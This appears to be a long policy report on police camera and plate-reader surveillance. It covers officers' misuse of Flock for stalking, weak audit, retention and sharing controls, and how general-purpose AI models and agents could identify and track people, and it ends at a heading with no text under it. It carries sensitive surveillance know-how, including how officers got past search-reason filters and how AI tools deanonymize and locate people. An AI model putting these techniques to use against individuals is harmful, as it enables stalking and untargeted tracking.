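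A wider definition of biometrics would still leave out clothing, and a jacket is enough to track someone home from a demonstration. Whether the definition covered a search would also depend on what the embedding contains, which police and judges can't see and vendors may not know. Legislators could include clothing, but then "biometric" would cover almost any description of a person. The Illinois exclusion for height and hair colour shows the difficulty, because without it a witness statement in a police computer would start to look like biometric data.

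The other remedy is to regulate the tracking itself, whatever feature the software matches, such as a red jacket, a gait or a face. This follows from Wessler's point that a constant winter outfit can work much like a face. A law could require authorisation for any automated search that links sightings of one person across several operators' cameras, or over more than a few hours. A vendor couldn't avoid the requirement by changing the model. The officer in the laptop case could search the station's own cameras straight away but would need permission to add the bus company's and the town's. As in the AI Act, the officer could seek permission afterwards in an emergency, and a search for a lost child could be exempt.

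Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. One large railway may have more cameras than ten shops, and two hours of someone's movements can be more revealing than two weeks. Legislators would also have to exclude officers who simply watch recordings, or the rule would cover ordinary detective work. Still, a judge can determine how many cameras and hours a search covered much more easily than whether a list of 512 numbers describes a coat or the person wearing it.

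Regulating tracking is therefore the better basic rule, with stricter conditions for tracking by features that people can't change, because these features make it possible to link someone's movements over months. Such a rule would still need to be enforced. France's 2012 decree also applied whether or not biometrics were used, and the police ignored it for years.

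## Which limits do police forces, cities and vendors set, and do they hold?

Police forces, cities and vendors set many of the everyday limits on these searches. They decide how long to keep data, who gets a login, what an officer has to enter before a search, and who checks the search afterwards. Flock provides the best evidence on whether these limits hold, because so many of its search logs (audit logs) have become public. Most of this evidence concerns licence plates, but a vendor can apply the same controls to searches for people.

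### Following wives, exes and strangers

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

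The method took no skill, since an officer only had to type in a plate number to see where the car had been, or put the plate on a "hot list" to get an alert whenever a camera detected it. The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, looked up his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times over roughly 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for trackers. She found out about Flock only because the chief told her in a text message, in which he claimed to have looked once. She later used the log site Have I Been Flocked? to find the other searches. State investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

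The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents the drivers suing Norfolk, keeps a list of such cases. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) reports that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them, and most came to light after victims complained. That may be changing, since the list credits audits with uncovering at least six cases, four of them since May 2026, and reporters' questions or analysis with uncovering at least five.

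The 46 known cases amount to about one in 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number "infinitesimally small". But it includes only officers who were caught, and the ACLU (2026) points out that nobody knows whether Flock's auditing tools catch 95 per cent of offenders or 5 per cent. There would be about 48 offenders in total if the tools caught 95 per cent, but 920, or one user in about 150, if they caught 5 per cent.

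### Retention periods

Until August 2026, Flock kept plate data for 30 days unless a customer or a law set another period. On 13 August, less than two weeks after the Post's investigation, Flock's chief executive announced a seven-day default in Langley (2026), *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. The car of Lee Schmidt, the Norfolk driver, passed a camera about four times a day, so a seven-day limit would leave about 28 sightings to search instead of 120.

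But existing customers keep their current periods, and any customer can choose a longer one. Flock Safety says the default doesn't apply to private-sector customers. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls the shorter period the most consequential reform but stresses that it is optional.

Another exception is Evidence Mode, which lets police keep data for longer. Langley describes it as a way for detectives to preserve specific data for an active investigation, but the ACLU quotes a broader description from Flock, in which the system preserves the data "when a search is tied to a case number". The exception is small if the system preserves only confirmed sightings of a suspect's car, but if it preserves every record searched, one nationwide search could preserve data on millions of drivers. Even if the system saves only the results, a search for a white van will save the movements of many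 white van owners.

Langley says that over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate number take place within a week. If so, most towns could adopt the shorter period without losing much, because the extra three weeks of data on every driver serve a small minority of searches. The ACLU would delete the data after 48 hours. Wyoming lawmakers have considered a three-minute limit for plates that match nothing, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026).

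A written retention limit works only if the data is actually deleted. In Bangor, Maine, plate cameras made by Leonardo, a competitor of Flock, kept data beyond the state's legal limit of 21 days. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) records that the company's technicians couldn't fix the problem when they learned of it. For recorded video, a city would also have to check that the index is deleted with the footage, since embeddings take so little storage.

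Short retention periods protect people whom nobody is interested in yet. They protect someone like Bakely much less, because an officer who looks several times a week can record each week's movements before the system deletes them. They also don't restrain software that analyses data as they arrive. Laperruque (2026), in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*, gives the example of US Customs and Border Protection, whose software looks for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop.

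### Access by role

The head of each agency decides which officers get a Flock login. An agency can give logins only to detectives, for example, and withdraw them when someone changes jobs.

An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again while suspended over allegations of sexual assault, because the police had left the account open. An Indianapolis officer allegedly borrowed a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access.

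In early August, Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory, which requires users to give a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. This makes it harder to use someone else's login, though an officer can still ask a colleague to run the search. Flock also plans to automatically suspend accounts whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator has reviewed that activity.

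Milwaukee's police went further and withdrew most officers' access after an officer allegedly tracked a romantic partner and the partner's ex nearly 180 times in two months. This is probably the most effective form of the control, because an officer without a login has to involve someone else to run a search. But it still relies on the people who keep their access. A Milwaukee internal-affairs detective investigating another officer's misuse of Flock now faces charges after allegedly misusing it too. In Braselton, the man following Bakely also decided who could log in.

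### "La la la la"

Flock has long asked officers to give a reason for each search, so that a supervisor can check it against the officer's work. The Institute for Justice obtained Norfolk's records through its lawsuit and found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked fewer than 3 per cent to a criminal case.

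Illinois bars out-of-state police from searching its license plate data over abortion or immigration, so in June 2025 Flock began rejecting searches whose stated reason contained certain words. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that they could type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had agreed with Flock on similar filters for his state's data, but in October 2025 he decided that they were easy to get around and called the agreement "meaningless".

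In December 2025, Flock made officers choose an offence from a menu, which it said would make audit reports clearer and help prevent prohibited uses (Colwell, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*). The menu stops officers from entering "hehehe" as a reason, but an officer with an improper reason can still select an acceptable one. The menu also offered loitering as a ground for searching thousands of towns.

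Case numbers are harder to make up on the spot. Flock has offered agencies an optional case-code requirement since July 2025 and has promised to make it compulsory by the end of 2026. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. A department's own rule isn't enough. Alexandria, Virginia, already required a case number or an adequate explanation, yet audit reports and emails showed at least 56 apparent violations, mostly searches that had neither.

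A compulsory field will prevent blank entries, but an officer can still enter the number of an unrelated case. To prevent that, the software would have to check the department's records to confirm that the case is open and that the officer is working on it. Langley didn't promise such a check in the announcement. Without it, the requirement is useful mainly if someone audits the searches and can follow up the case numbers.

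### What an audit log can catch

In October 2025, the ACLU argued that audit logs are a weak check because officers describe their own searches. Its main example was a Texas officer who searched for a woman's car and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Reporters found the search because the officer had been candid, and the ACLU expects other officers to leave such words out as a result. Reporters have also obtained a text message in which an officer on a federal task force complained about losing access, apparently because someone had entered "immigration" as a reason under a colleague's account.

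Flock, however, argues that its logs help expose abuse. In a TED talk in April 2026, Langley said investigators had used them to examine the case of a police chief in northern Georgia who had tracked an ex-partner. Ulevitch made the same argument about some 40 officers who, he said, would otherwise have escaped punishment.

The disagreement is partly about different columns of the log. Officers write the reason themselves, but the software records the account, the plate and the time. Hundreds of searches for the same two cars, many of them after midnight, look suspicious whatever reason the officer gave. The log is therefore good evidence against a stalker, but poor evidence against an officer who runs one search for a forbidden purpose and gives "investigation" as the reason, because that search looks like thousands of others.

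This advantage is smaller when officers search for people. An officer who follows a woman by her appearance might search for a blue coat on Monday and a red handbag on Tuesday, and no plate number would link the two entries. To notice the pattern, an auditor would need to see which results the officer opened.

Even a good log has no effect until somebody reads it. In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, which flags patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. More than a third of customers had adopted it by mid-August, and Flock promised to make it compulsory by the end of the year. Flock says that a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches, which is some evidence that it works. But no independent evaluator has tested it, and the alerts go to the agency's own administrators. *Clocking Flock*,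 an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, notes that many of the August changes also depend on customers to enforce them.

Atlanta's police examined 115,578 of their own searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07 per cent, according to Abusaid's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026). By November the department had revised its policy, set up monthly audits and tightened access, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). In Kalamazoo, Michigan, the police review flagged searches every month and report to a citizens' board. They found that every search flagged in October complied with policy, according to Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026).

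These audits are better than none, and Atlanta's led to real changes. But the 0.07 per cent figure covers only searches that looked wrong to the department. The true share may be far from that, because a search with a false but plausible reason would pass the audit. An outside auditor could get a better estimate by picking a few hundred searches at random and tracing each to a case file.

But outside auditors are rare. Thirteen states require police to audit their plate searches, according to the Policing Project, but a department can often do this itself. Alexandria's police say that state law bars a traditional outside audit, and in October they still hadn't decided who would review their searches (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria police still haven’t decided who will review their license plate reader*).

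Several cases surfaced only after a victim or a reporter looked through published logs. Flock has made such checks harder. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police officer explaining that, from 11 December 2025, the logs of searches by other agencies no longer included officers' names or licence plates. Flock said it aimed to protect officers and active investigations.

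In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, van Pelt defends publishing unredacted logs as the only working check on abuse, and criticises the ACLU and EFF for supporting laws that would prevent it. But publishing a plate number also reveals that police were interested in the owner, who may be a witness or a victim. An independent reviewer with access to the full log could catch someone using the system for stalking without making everyone else's plates public, and drivers could be allowed to ask about their own plates.

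The consequences of misuse vary too. San Jose fired an officer who allegedly looked up a woman for his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence. Prosecutors brought no charges, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover plate data. At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime.

### Nine of ten Californian agencies

An agency that joins Flock's network can choose which other agencies may search its cameras. In California, a 2015 law limits that choice by letting public agencies share license plate data only with other public agencies. The state's attorney general said in 2023 that this means only California agencies.

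Secure Justice's *NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1* (November 2026) checked the logs of ten agencies in northern California against this law. Out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the data of nine. The tenth, Napa, had supplied only one month of logs. The share of outside searches that came from out-of-state or federal agencies varied widely:

| Agency | Share of outside searches |
|---|---|
| Rohnert Park | 34.6% |
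| Auburn | 29.9% |
| Lakeport | 17.7% |
| Elk Grove | 16.7% |
| Rocklin | 0.85% |

In Rohnert Park, that came to 665,365 searches. Houston's police alone searched Auburn's data 991,211 times, more often than any Californian agency did. Secure Justice campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance, but it took its counts from official logs, and they are the clearest outside measurement of whether police followed a sharing rule. The logs cover periods from one month to about 55 months, so they don't establish how much of the access continues. The raw totals are also less dramatic than they look because they include every search of the whole network, as Plano's log does.

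Pflugerville, Texas, learned from a resident's records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to its data. The city shut down and covered its cameras. In both states, local police seem to have known little about who was searching their cameras, although the information was in their own logs.

Lawsuits have achieved more in some places. The sheriff of Marin County, near San Francisco, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop sharing license plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, according to the ACLU. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, which had refused to stop.

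Since August, Flock has also promised filters by offence, so that one town could let another search its cameras for a stolen car but not for immigration enforcement. These will have the same weakness as the word filters, because the searching officer names the offence. Blocking by agency is more dependable, because each login is tied to an agency, such as Houston's police, whatever the officer types. The system could therefore enforce California's rule automatically.

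Contracts can weaken these settings. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, notes that Flock's default agreement gives it a licence to share plate data. Langley replies that customers own their data and choose who receives it, but concedes that some of the contract's wording has confused people.

### Asking the council first

Some cities require a public decision before the police buy surveillance technology. Under Seattle's 2017 ordinance, a department must publish a report on the technology's likely effects before the city council votes on the purchase. Oakland's 2018 ordinance adds a commission of residents, which reviews each proposal and the police's annual reports. New York City's 2020 law is weaker. It requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and invite comments, but gives the council no vote.

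These laws make it hard to buy software as quietly as the French police bought BriefCam, but they seldom stop a purchase. Seattle's council approved street cameras and a real-time crime centre in 2024. In December 2025, Oakland's council approved a contract with Flock against the commission's advice. New York's inspector general found in 2022 that the police had mostly met the law's requirements, but had written policies so general that readers could learn little about individual tools.

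When a council approves a system, it also knows little about how the police will use it a year later, so Seattle had the Policing Project at New York University audit its crime centre. KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) reports that the 77-page audit found safeguards in place but gaps in privacy, data retention and oversight. One of the audit's 19 recommendations is that police should generally need a warrant before using several cameras to track a person's movements, except during certain active incidents. This requirement would apply regardless of which feature the software matched. The recommendation suggests that Seattle's approval process had not set a strong enough limit on the most revealing use of the cameras.

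### New Zealand's list of police technology

In early 2020, New Zealand police tested Clearview AI, a face recognition service built on photographs from the internet, without telling their own commissioner or the country's privacy commissioner. After the press revealed the trial, the police adopted a policy that requires staff to get approval from senior managers before testing or adopting a new technology or using an existing one in a new way. They also set up a panel of outside experts and began publishing a list of the technologies they use.

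The policy covers informal trials like those of BriefCam in France, so nobody can put off the legal questions until the software is popular. Journalists and residents can also use the list to ask specific questions.

It has less influence on individual searches. In 2021, officers looking for women who had travelled to Northland in breach of Covid restrictions falsely recorded the women's car as stolen so that they could track it with a network of plate cameras. The police admitted this the following year. The technology was known and the system required a reason, but an officer gave a false one.

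### Denver changes supplier

A city that loses confidence in these controls can end the contract. About 100 American cities have cancelled or rejected Flock contracts or switched off cameras, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock cited in NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (August 2026). El Cerrito, California, voted three to two against renewing its contract. Police in Lufkin, Texas, disabled all their Flock cameras after a grand jury indicted an officer who allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

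Denver instead replaced Flock, signing a one-year deal with Axon for plate readers in 2026 after residents objected that Flock's data might reach immigration enforcement. Langley told NPR that the switch made little sense because Axon also works with the immigration authorities. Axon has contracts worth several million dollars with the Department of Homeland Security for products including body cameras and Tasers. Axon's chief executive says the company's privacy controls are helping it win customers from Flock.

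Matthew Guariglia of EFF warned that such cities are "just replacing one color of camera for another" and that the dangers will remain. He is right about the capability, since Denver's police can still look up where a car has been. Leaving Flock may still limit sharing, because it keeps a city's new data out of the national network that many outside agencies search. Whether Denver's drivers are better off depends on who can search Axon's system. The same questions also apply to Axon about how long data is kept, what reasons officers must give for searches and how searches are logged.

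Cancelling a camera system without replacing it is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on how officers behave. But police then lose the cameras' help in finding stolen cars and missing people, and cameras in the next town will still record residents' cars.

### The controls compared

| Control | What it acts on | Who enforces it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | How far back a search can reach | The vendor's software, on settings chosen by the customer or set by law | Works if deletion works, which it didn't in Bangor. Little help against repeated searches |
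| Access by role | Who can search | The agency's administrators | Failed in Akron and Indianapolis. Milwaukee cut access sharply, but only after misuse |
| Reason or case number | The purpose of a search | The officer who fills it in, then any auditor | Weak. Officers enter vague or false reasons, and filters based on them fail |
| Audit log | Misuse that has already happened | Supervisors, and sometimes victims and reporters | Strong evidence once someone looks. Often nobody did until a victim complained |
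| Sharing limits | Which outside agencies can search | The agency's settings, state law and courts | Outsiders searched the data of nine of ten Californian agencies despite the law |
| Council approval | The purchase | Elected councils | Makes purchases public but seldom stops them. Weak on later use |
| Published policies and technology lists | Secret purchases and trials | The police, with outside reviewers | Useful for scrutiny. New York's policies were vague, and New Zealand's didn't prevent a false entry |
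| Cancelling the contract | The cameras and the network | The city | Ends collection if nothing replaces the system. In Denver the capability remained |

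## What changes when a general-purpose AI model runs the search?

With the tools described so far, the officer chooses what to search for, looks through the results and decides where to look next. A general-purpose AI model can take over much of this work. Such a model is not built for a single task; examples are large language models and vision-language models, which also handle images. It can search for what people do as well as what they wear, run a many-step search by itself, and combine camera data with police files and commercial records, but it still can't find anyone whom no camera filmed.

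### Searching for behaviour

Text embeddings already let an operator type "pink hair" instead of choosing from a menu. Researchers are extending typed searches to behaviour, such as distinguishing someone walking down stairs from someone falling down them. In *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval*, Vu, Tran Thi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,978 such searches on 36,773 images. Several embedding models ranked the images. Where the rankings differed, a general-purpose model from Google compared the leading candidates with the typed description and reordered them. The right image came first in 85 per cent of searches and among the first five in 98 per cent.

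Falling is easy to see in a picture, but an officer who types "person casing a shop" is asking about someone's intentions. The software can only rank people by how closely they resemble what its training data associated with those words.

A language model can also split a complicated request into parts. According to NVIDIA's *Search Workflow*, a manual for its video search toolkit, the model separates the actions in a request from the clothing, cameras and times, and then picks a search method. If the request is for someone in a yellow safety vest carrying boxes, the software first looks for clips of people carrying boxes and then ranks those by clothing. By default, a vision-language model then checks the resulting clips against each part of the request, and can reject a clip if the person is wearing the vest but not carrying boxes.

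Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that Flock announced plain-language search of police records and images in August 2025. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes a watch list feature that WIRED found in Flock's code. It monitors video cameras in part of a city until someone matching a description appears. The example description is "person wearing scrubs", which could match hundreds of people near a hospital. Flock blocks some search terms, including ones about race, ethnicity and religion. Some of the searches that 404 Media found mentioned race, so officers either ran them before the block or got around it.

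### An agent that questions the witness

Suppose the officer in the laptop case has no picture of the thief, only a witness. The officer would then have to ask useful questions, work out which cameras matter and rule out people who couldn't have been in both places the witness mentions. *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do this. An agent is a language model that chooses its next step, uses software tools and reads the results before choosing again.

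The benchmark uses recordings of 1,273 people at a factory and a university campus, with 16 synchronised cameras. The people had consented to the use of the data. The 2,691 tasks fall into three groups:

- Who (989 tasks): the agent reads a finished conversation with a witness and picks out the person.
- Where (550 tasks): the witness saw the person in an area with several cameras. The agent asks which part of the area it was and what the person looked like.
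- When (1,152 tasks): the witness reports two sightings, with rough times, and the agent works out who could have made the journey.

In the time tasks, the agent can apply a travel-time filter at any point. The filter removes anyone who reached the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than the longest recorded journey between the two. In one task, applying the filter once removed 16 of 19 candidates, and the agent identified the right person in three turns.

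The witness can describe only the person's apparent gender and the colours of their upper and lower clothing. The agent doesn't know this, so it may waste a turn asking about a hat. It has 20 turns in all. For the place and time tasks, Kim and colleagues weighted each success by the number of turns it took:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ × τᵢ* / max(τᵢ, τᵢ*)

N is the number of tasks, sᵢ is 1 if the agent names the right person and 0 if it doesn't, τᵢ is the number of turns it took, and τᵢ* is the number an ideal agent would need. An agent that takes eight turns on a two-turn task scores 0.25 for a right answer.

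| Model | Place: score | Place: right person | Time: score | Time: right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.338 | 73.1% | 0.590 | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 74.5% | 0.567 | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.319 | 74.9% | 0.556 | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.383 | 76.0% | 0.548 | 83.6% |

The agents usually found the right person, but they did so inefficiently. When Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at a place task, it took 6.7 turns on average where about two would have been enough. Kim and colleagues conclude from the best scores, 0.383 and 0.590, that the benchmark is far from solved, which is true of efficiency. In a police search, the extra questions might be tedious for a witness, but they would not stop the police from identifying the suspect.

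The kind of failure matters more to bystanders, because an agent that gives up is much safer for someone dressed like the target than one that guesses wrong. On the time tasks, 91 per cent of GPT-4o's failures were wrong guesses, so it named the wrong person in about 18 per cent of all tasks. GPT-5.2 often ran out of turns instead, and named the wrong person in at most about 6 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with tools removed. Without the time check, it answered 31.0 per cent of the time tasks correctly, down from 80.6 per cent. With no tools, it answered 11.4 per cent correctly. On the place tasks, removing the questions about location lowered its accuracy by 33.8 percentage points. A more capable model probably couldn't make up most of this loss, because it would still not know who was where or how long the journey takes.

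These results are optimistic in some ways, because the witness is a program that always gives the right colours and the two sites are tiny compared with a city. The agent also reads a table that already labels each person with 24 attributes, rather than working from video, so the benchmark leaves out the errors that software makes with dark or blurred footage. But all four models are now well behind the best available, and no results for newer ones seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

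### Faster than the experts, with more wrong answers

A newer model has run real video searches, although not of security footage. The Video Browser Showdown is a contest in which experts search large video collections under time pressure. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues, 2026) gave past contest tasks to a team of agents built on Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model that ran on a single graphics processor. The agents used the same search program that human experts had used in the 2026 contest.

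In each of three runs, the agents found the scene in nine of the 11 tasks that started from a written description. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run beat the fastest expert. In nearly half of the successful runs, including those with other settings, the first query ranked the right scene below the first hundred results, and the agents found it by rewording the query or switching to another kind of search. An officer may not have the patience to keep searching after a bad first page of results.

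The agents also submitted 59 wrong answers, compared with 10 from the experts. In these tasks, a referee program flagged each wrong answer and the search continued. A police search has no such check, so an agent would stop at the first stranger it mistook for the target unless an officer noticed the error.

Some of these errors look avoidable. The contest releases its descriptions in stages, and the part of the system that examines results made 28 of its 30 wrong submissions before the final stage. When Jäckl and colleagues showed it the same scenes with the full description, it rejected 26 of the 28. In another type of task, they tried a second agent that looked for reasons to reject each result. This check was useful, but it caught only a third of the wrong answers and threw out about 5 per cent of the right ones.

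### A second opinion on a change of clothes

General models can also compare pictures of people directly. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) reports a test on recordings from seven office cameras over seven months, during which people changed their clothes. Two specialist re-identification models each drew up a shortlist. If their first choices differed, a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked the pictures from both lists. The right person came first in 64.4 per cent of searches, 12.9 percentage points more than with the better specialist alone. None of the three models had been trained on this footage.

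The recordings include only 22 people, so the exact gain may not hold in a railway station. Still, changing clothes has been one of the better protections against appearance search, and a general-purpose model weakened that protection without special training.

The model's rankings were less stable than the average suggests. When the researchers swapped the order of the two specialists' candidates in a test with shorter lists, the model put a different person first in 18 to 31 per cent of the disputed searches, depending on the scenario. It also made at least one crude mistake, treating long hair as a sign that someone was a woman and moving the right person down the list. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether the software would have picked the same suspect if the pictures had come in another order.

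### Flock's OS Investigate

A person's route reveals much more when software combines it with other records. In August 2026, WIRED reported that Flock had built an AI tool to do this, first called Nightshift and now OS Investigate. Constantin (2026) writes in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* that the tool can connect vehicle scans with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can use a number plate to find a name, an address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

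WIRED's reporters and an independent researcher reconstructed the interface of Flock's AI tool from code on the company's login pages. It has 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 search for patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. The officer enters a place, a time period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that match.

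One prompt lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, to find possible witnesses. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A third maps the homes of everyone arrested more than twice in two years and requests a detailed profile of three of those people. The tool leaves out buses, lorries and company vans, so it concentrates on private cars.

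Pattern searches predate this tool. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, describes earlier Flock features that find vehicles often seen together or alert police to suspect vehicles detected in several states. Stanley objects that such searches generate suspicion instead of following up on existing suspicion, and doubts that any pattern of movement can identify criminals without also flagging far more innocent people than criminals.

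Arithmetic supports the doubt about the three-shop search. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a town's cameras in three days, and ten of them belong to a gang of shoplifters. If all ten stop at three or more shops, and so do 5 per cent of the other cars, the search returns about 5,010 cars, of which about one in 500 belongs to the gang. A narrower pattern can be a good lead, because very few cars will have been near three burglaries on three different nights at the time of each.

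OS Investigate's main addition is that an officer can search for a pattern, identify the people who match it and check their backgrounds in one request. Previously, an officer with 5,010 plates would have had to look up the owners in other systems, which was a strong reason to narrow or drop the search.

WIRED's reporters had no access to the working tool, and the files did not show the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, so Flock may block some requests that the interface seems to allow. The interface asks for a reason but apparently accepts one of any length. Flock says that OS Investigate is separate from its plate readers and helps investigators work across information their agencies already have. A small group of agencies is testing it, and Flock says it may change before general release. Nothing published so far shows how often those agencies have used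 the pattern prompts, or on whom.

### Names and places from small clues

General models can sometimes identify people without a police database. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web access correctly named 226 of the users (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The success rate is likely to be lower for most anonymous accounts, because people who once published their names are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. In a harder test on interview transcripts, the agent seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists.

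These clues were in text, but a person's route across cameras also contains small clues, such as arriving at an office at nine and a school gate at half past three. An agent could plausibly use them to find the person's name without a face match, although nobody seems to have published a test of this on camera data.

General models are much worse at matching faces than models built for the task. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared models by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. On one standard test, the rate was about 5 per cent for a model adapted to faces and between 9 and 34 per cent for the general ones. Even at 9 per cent, a search of the 16.5 million records in Britain's Police National Database would return about 1.5 million strangers. The models tested were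 fairly small, and larger ones may do better, but police trying to identify a face have little reason to give up dedicated face recognition.

Models are better at recognising places, at least in some kinds of photograph. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports 61 per cent accuracy on images like those posted on social media, but poor results on ordinary street views. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts. Police already know where their own cameras are, so this ability matters mainly for pictures from elsewhere. If the laptop thief had posted a photograph from a café, a model might have suggested which street's recordings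 to request.

### What still depends on the cameras and the index

The agents that Jäckl and colleagues built could examine just over one scene a second. At that rate, examining all 60 million sightings in the example city's monthly index would take nearly two years on one graphics processor, whereas comparing their embeddings takes a fraction of a second. More processors would shorten the wait but raise the cost. To search a whole city, the model therefore needs the index to produce a shortlist.

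The model can't choose the right person if the shortlist doesn't include them. The agents in the video contest did badly at finding a particular clip among underwater or surgical recordings, where scenes look much alike. In 146 of 154 failed runs, the right clip never appeared in the search results. Security footage is also repetitive, with thousands of people in dark coats walking down the same corridor, so similar failures are likely.

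Deleting the index therefore still limits what a general model can do. NVIDIA's toolkit deletes its embeddings after 48 hours by default. The videos stay in storage but cannot be searched until someone loads them again. But an operator can change that period, and anyone who still has the recordings can build a new index.

In a small search, a general-purpose model can look at every sighting without narrowing them down first. The cameras near the station recorded about 5,000 sightings in the half hour after the theft. Once ordinary detection software had cut these out of the video, a model checking one per second could look at them all in less than an hour and a half.

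## Which of these controls carry over to general-purpose AI?

Controls on the recordings carry over best, because a general-purpose model can't search video that the police no longer have or never obtained. Controls tied to a particular product carry over worst. Police can switch off face recognition in BriefCam, but a general-purpose model has no separate tracking function to switch off. A force using such a model may not need to buy a surveillance product.

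### Three ways to run the same search

Suppose the officer in the laptop case wants a general model to trace the thief through the recordings from the sixty cameras. There are three ways to do it:

- **In a police product.** A company such as Flock builds the model into its own software, with its own logins, logs and index.
- **Over the internet.** The officer uploads recordings that the force already holds to a model such as Claude or ChatGPT, which runs on somebody else's servers.
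- **On the force's own machines.** The officer uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, like the one in the video search contest.

| Control | What it acts on | In a police product | Over the internet | On the force's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to index | The index | Carries over | Partly, since small searches need no index | Partly, for the same reason |
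| Approval for each case | The user | Carries over | Carries over, but the model won't ask for it | Carries over, but the model won't ask for it |
| Retention period | Recordings and index | Carries over | Carries over, except for uploaded copies | Carries over, except for exported copies |
| Audit log | The user | Carries over | Partly, since the provider holds much of the log | Only if the force sets one up |
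| Removing a function | The function | Weak | Weak | Fails |
| Approval before purchase | The supplier | Carries over, but updates can bypass it | Fails if the force already has an account | Fails, since the model is free |
| Vendor terms | The supplier and the user | Carry over | Carry over, if the provider notices a breach | Fail in practice |

### Deleting the video still works

Deleting recordings and index entries has the same effect whichever model the police use, but it doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. Once the officer uploads half an hour of station video, the provider has a copy that the station's deletion schedule doesn't cover.

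A general model can also describe each sighting in a sentence, such as "man, red jacket, rucksack, heading north". At 200 bytes each, descriptions of all 60 million sightings in the example city would take 12 gigabytes, about a fifth of the space the embeddings need. Anyone could then search them like any other text. A retention rule that covers only video and biometric templates would let the police keep these descriptions for years.

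Requiring legal authority to index footage is a less reliable control, because a small search needs no index. A law that only forbids building an index would hinder a search of the whole city but would not cover a search of half an hour of station video. The French ruling against Nice has better wording, because it requires a law authorizing systematic, automatic analysis of footage, whether or not the software stores anything.

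The AI Act's ban on certain face databases is narrower. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, a guide for customers, describes it as a ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not cover an index of jackets, and it probably does not cover a model that compares pictures without storing them.

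### One request, hundreds of searches

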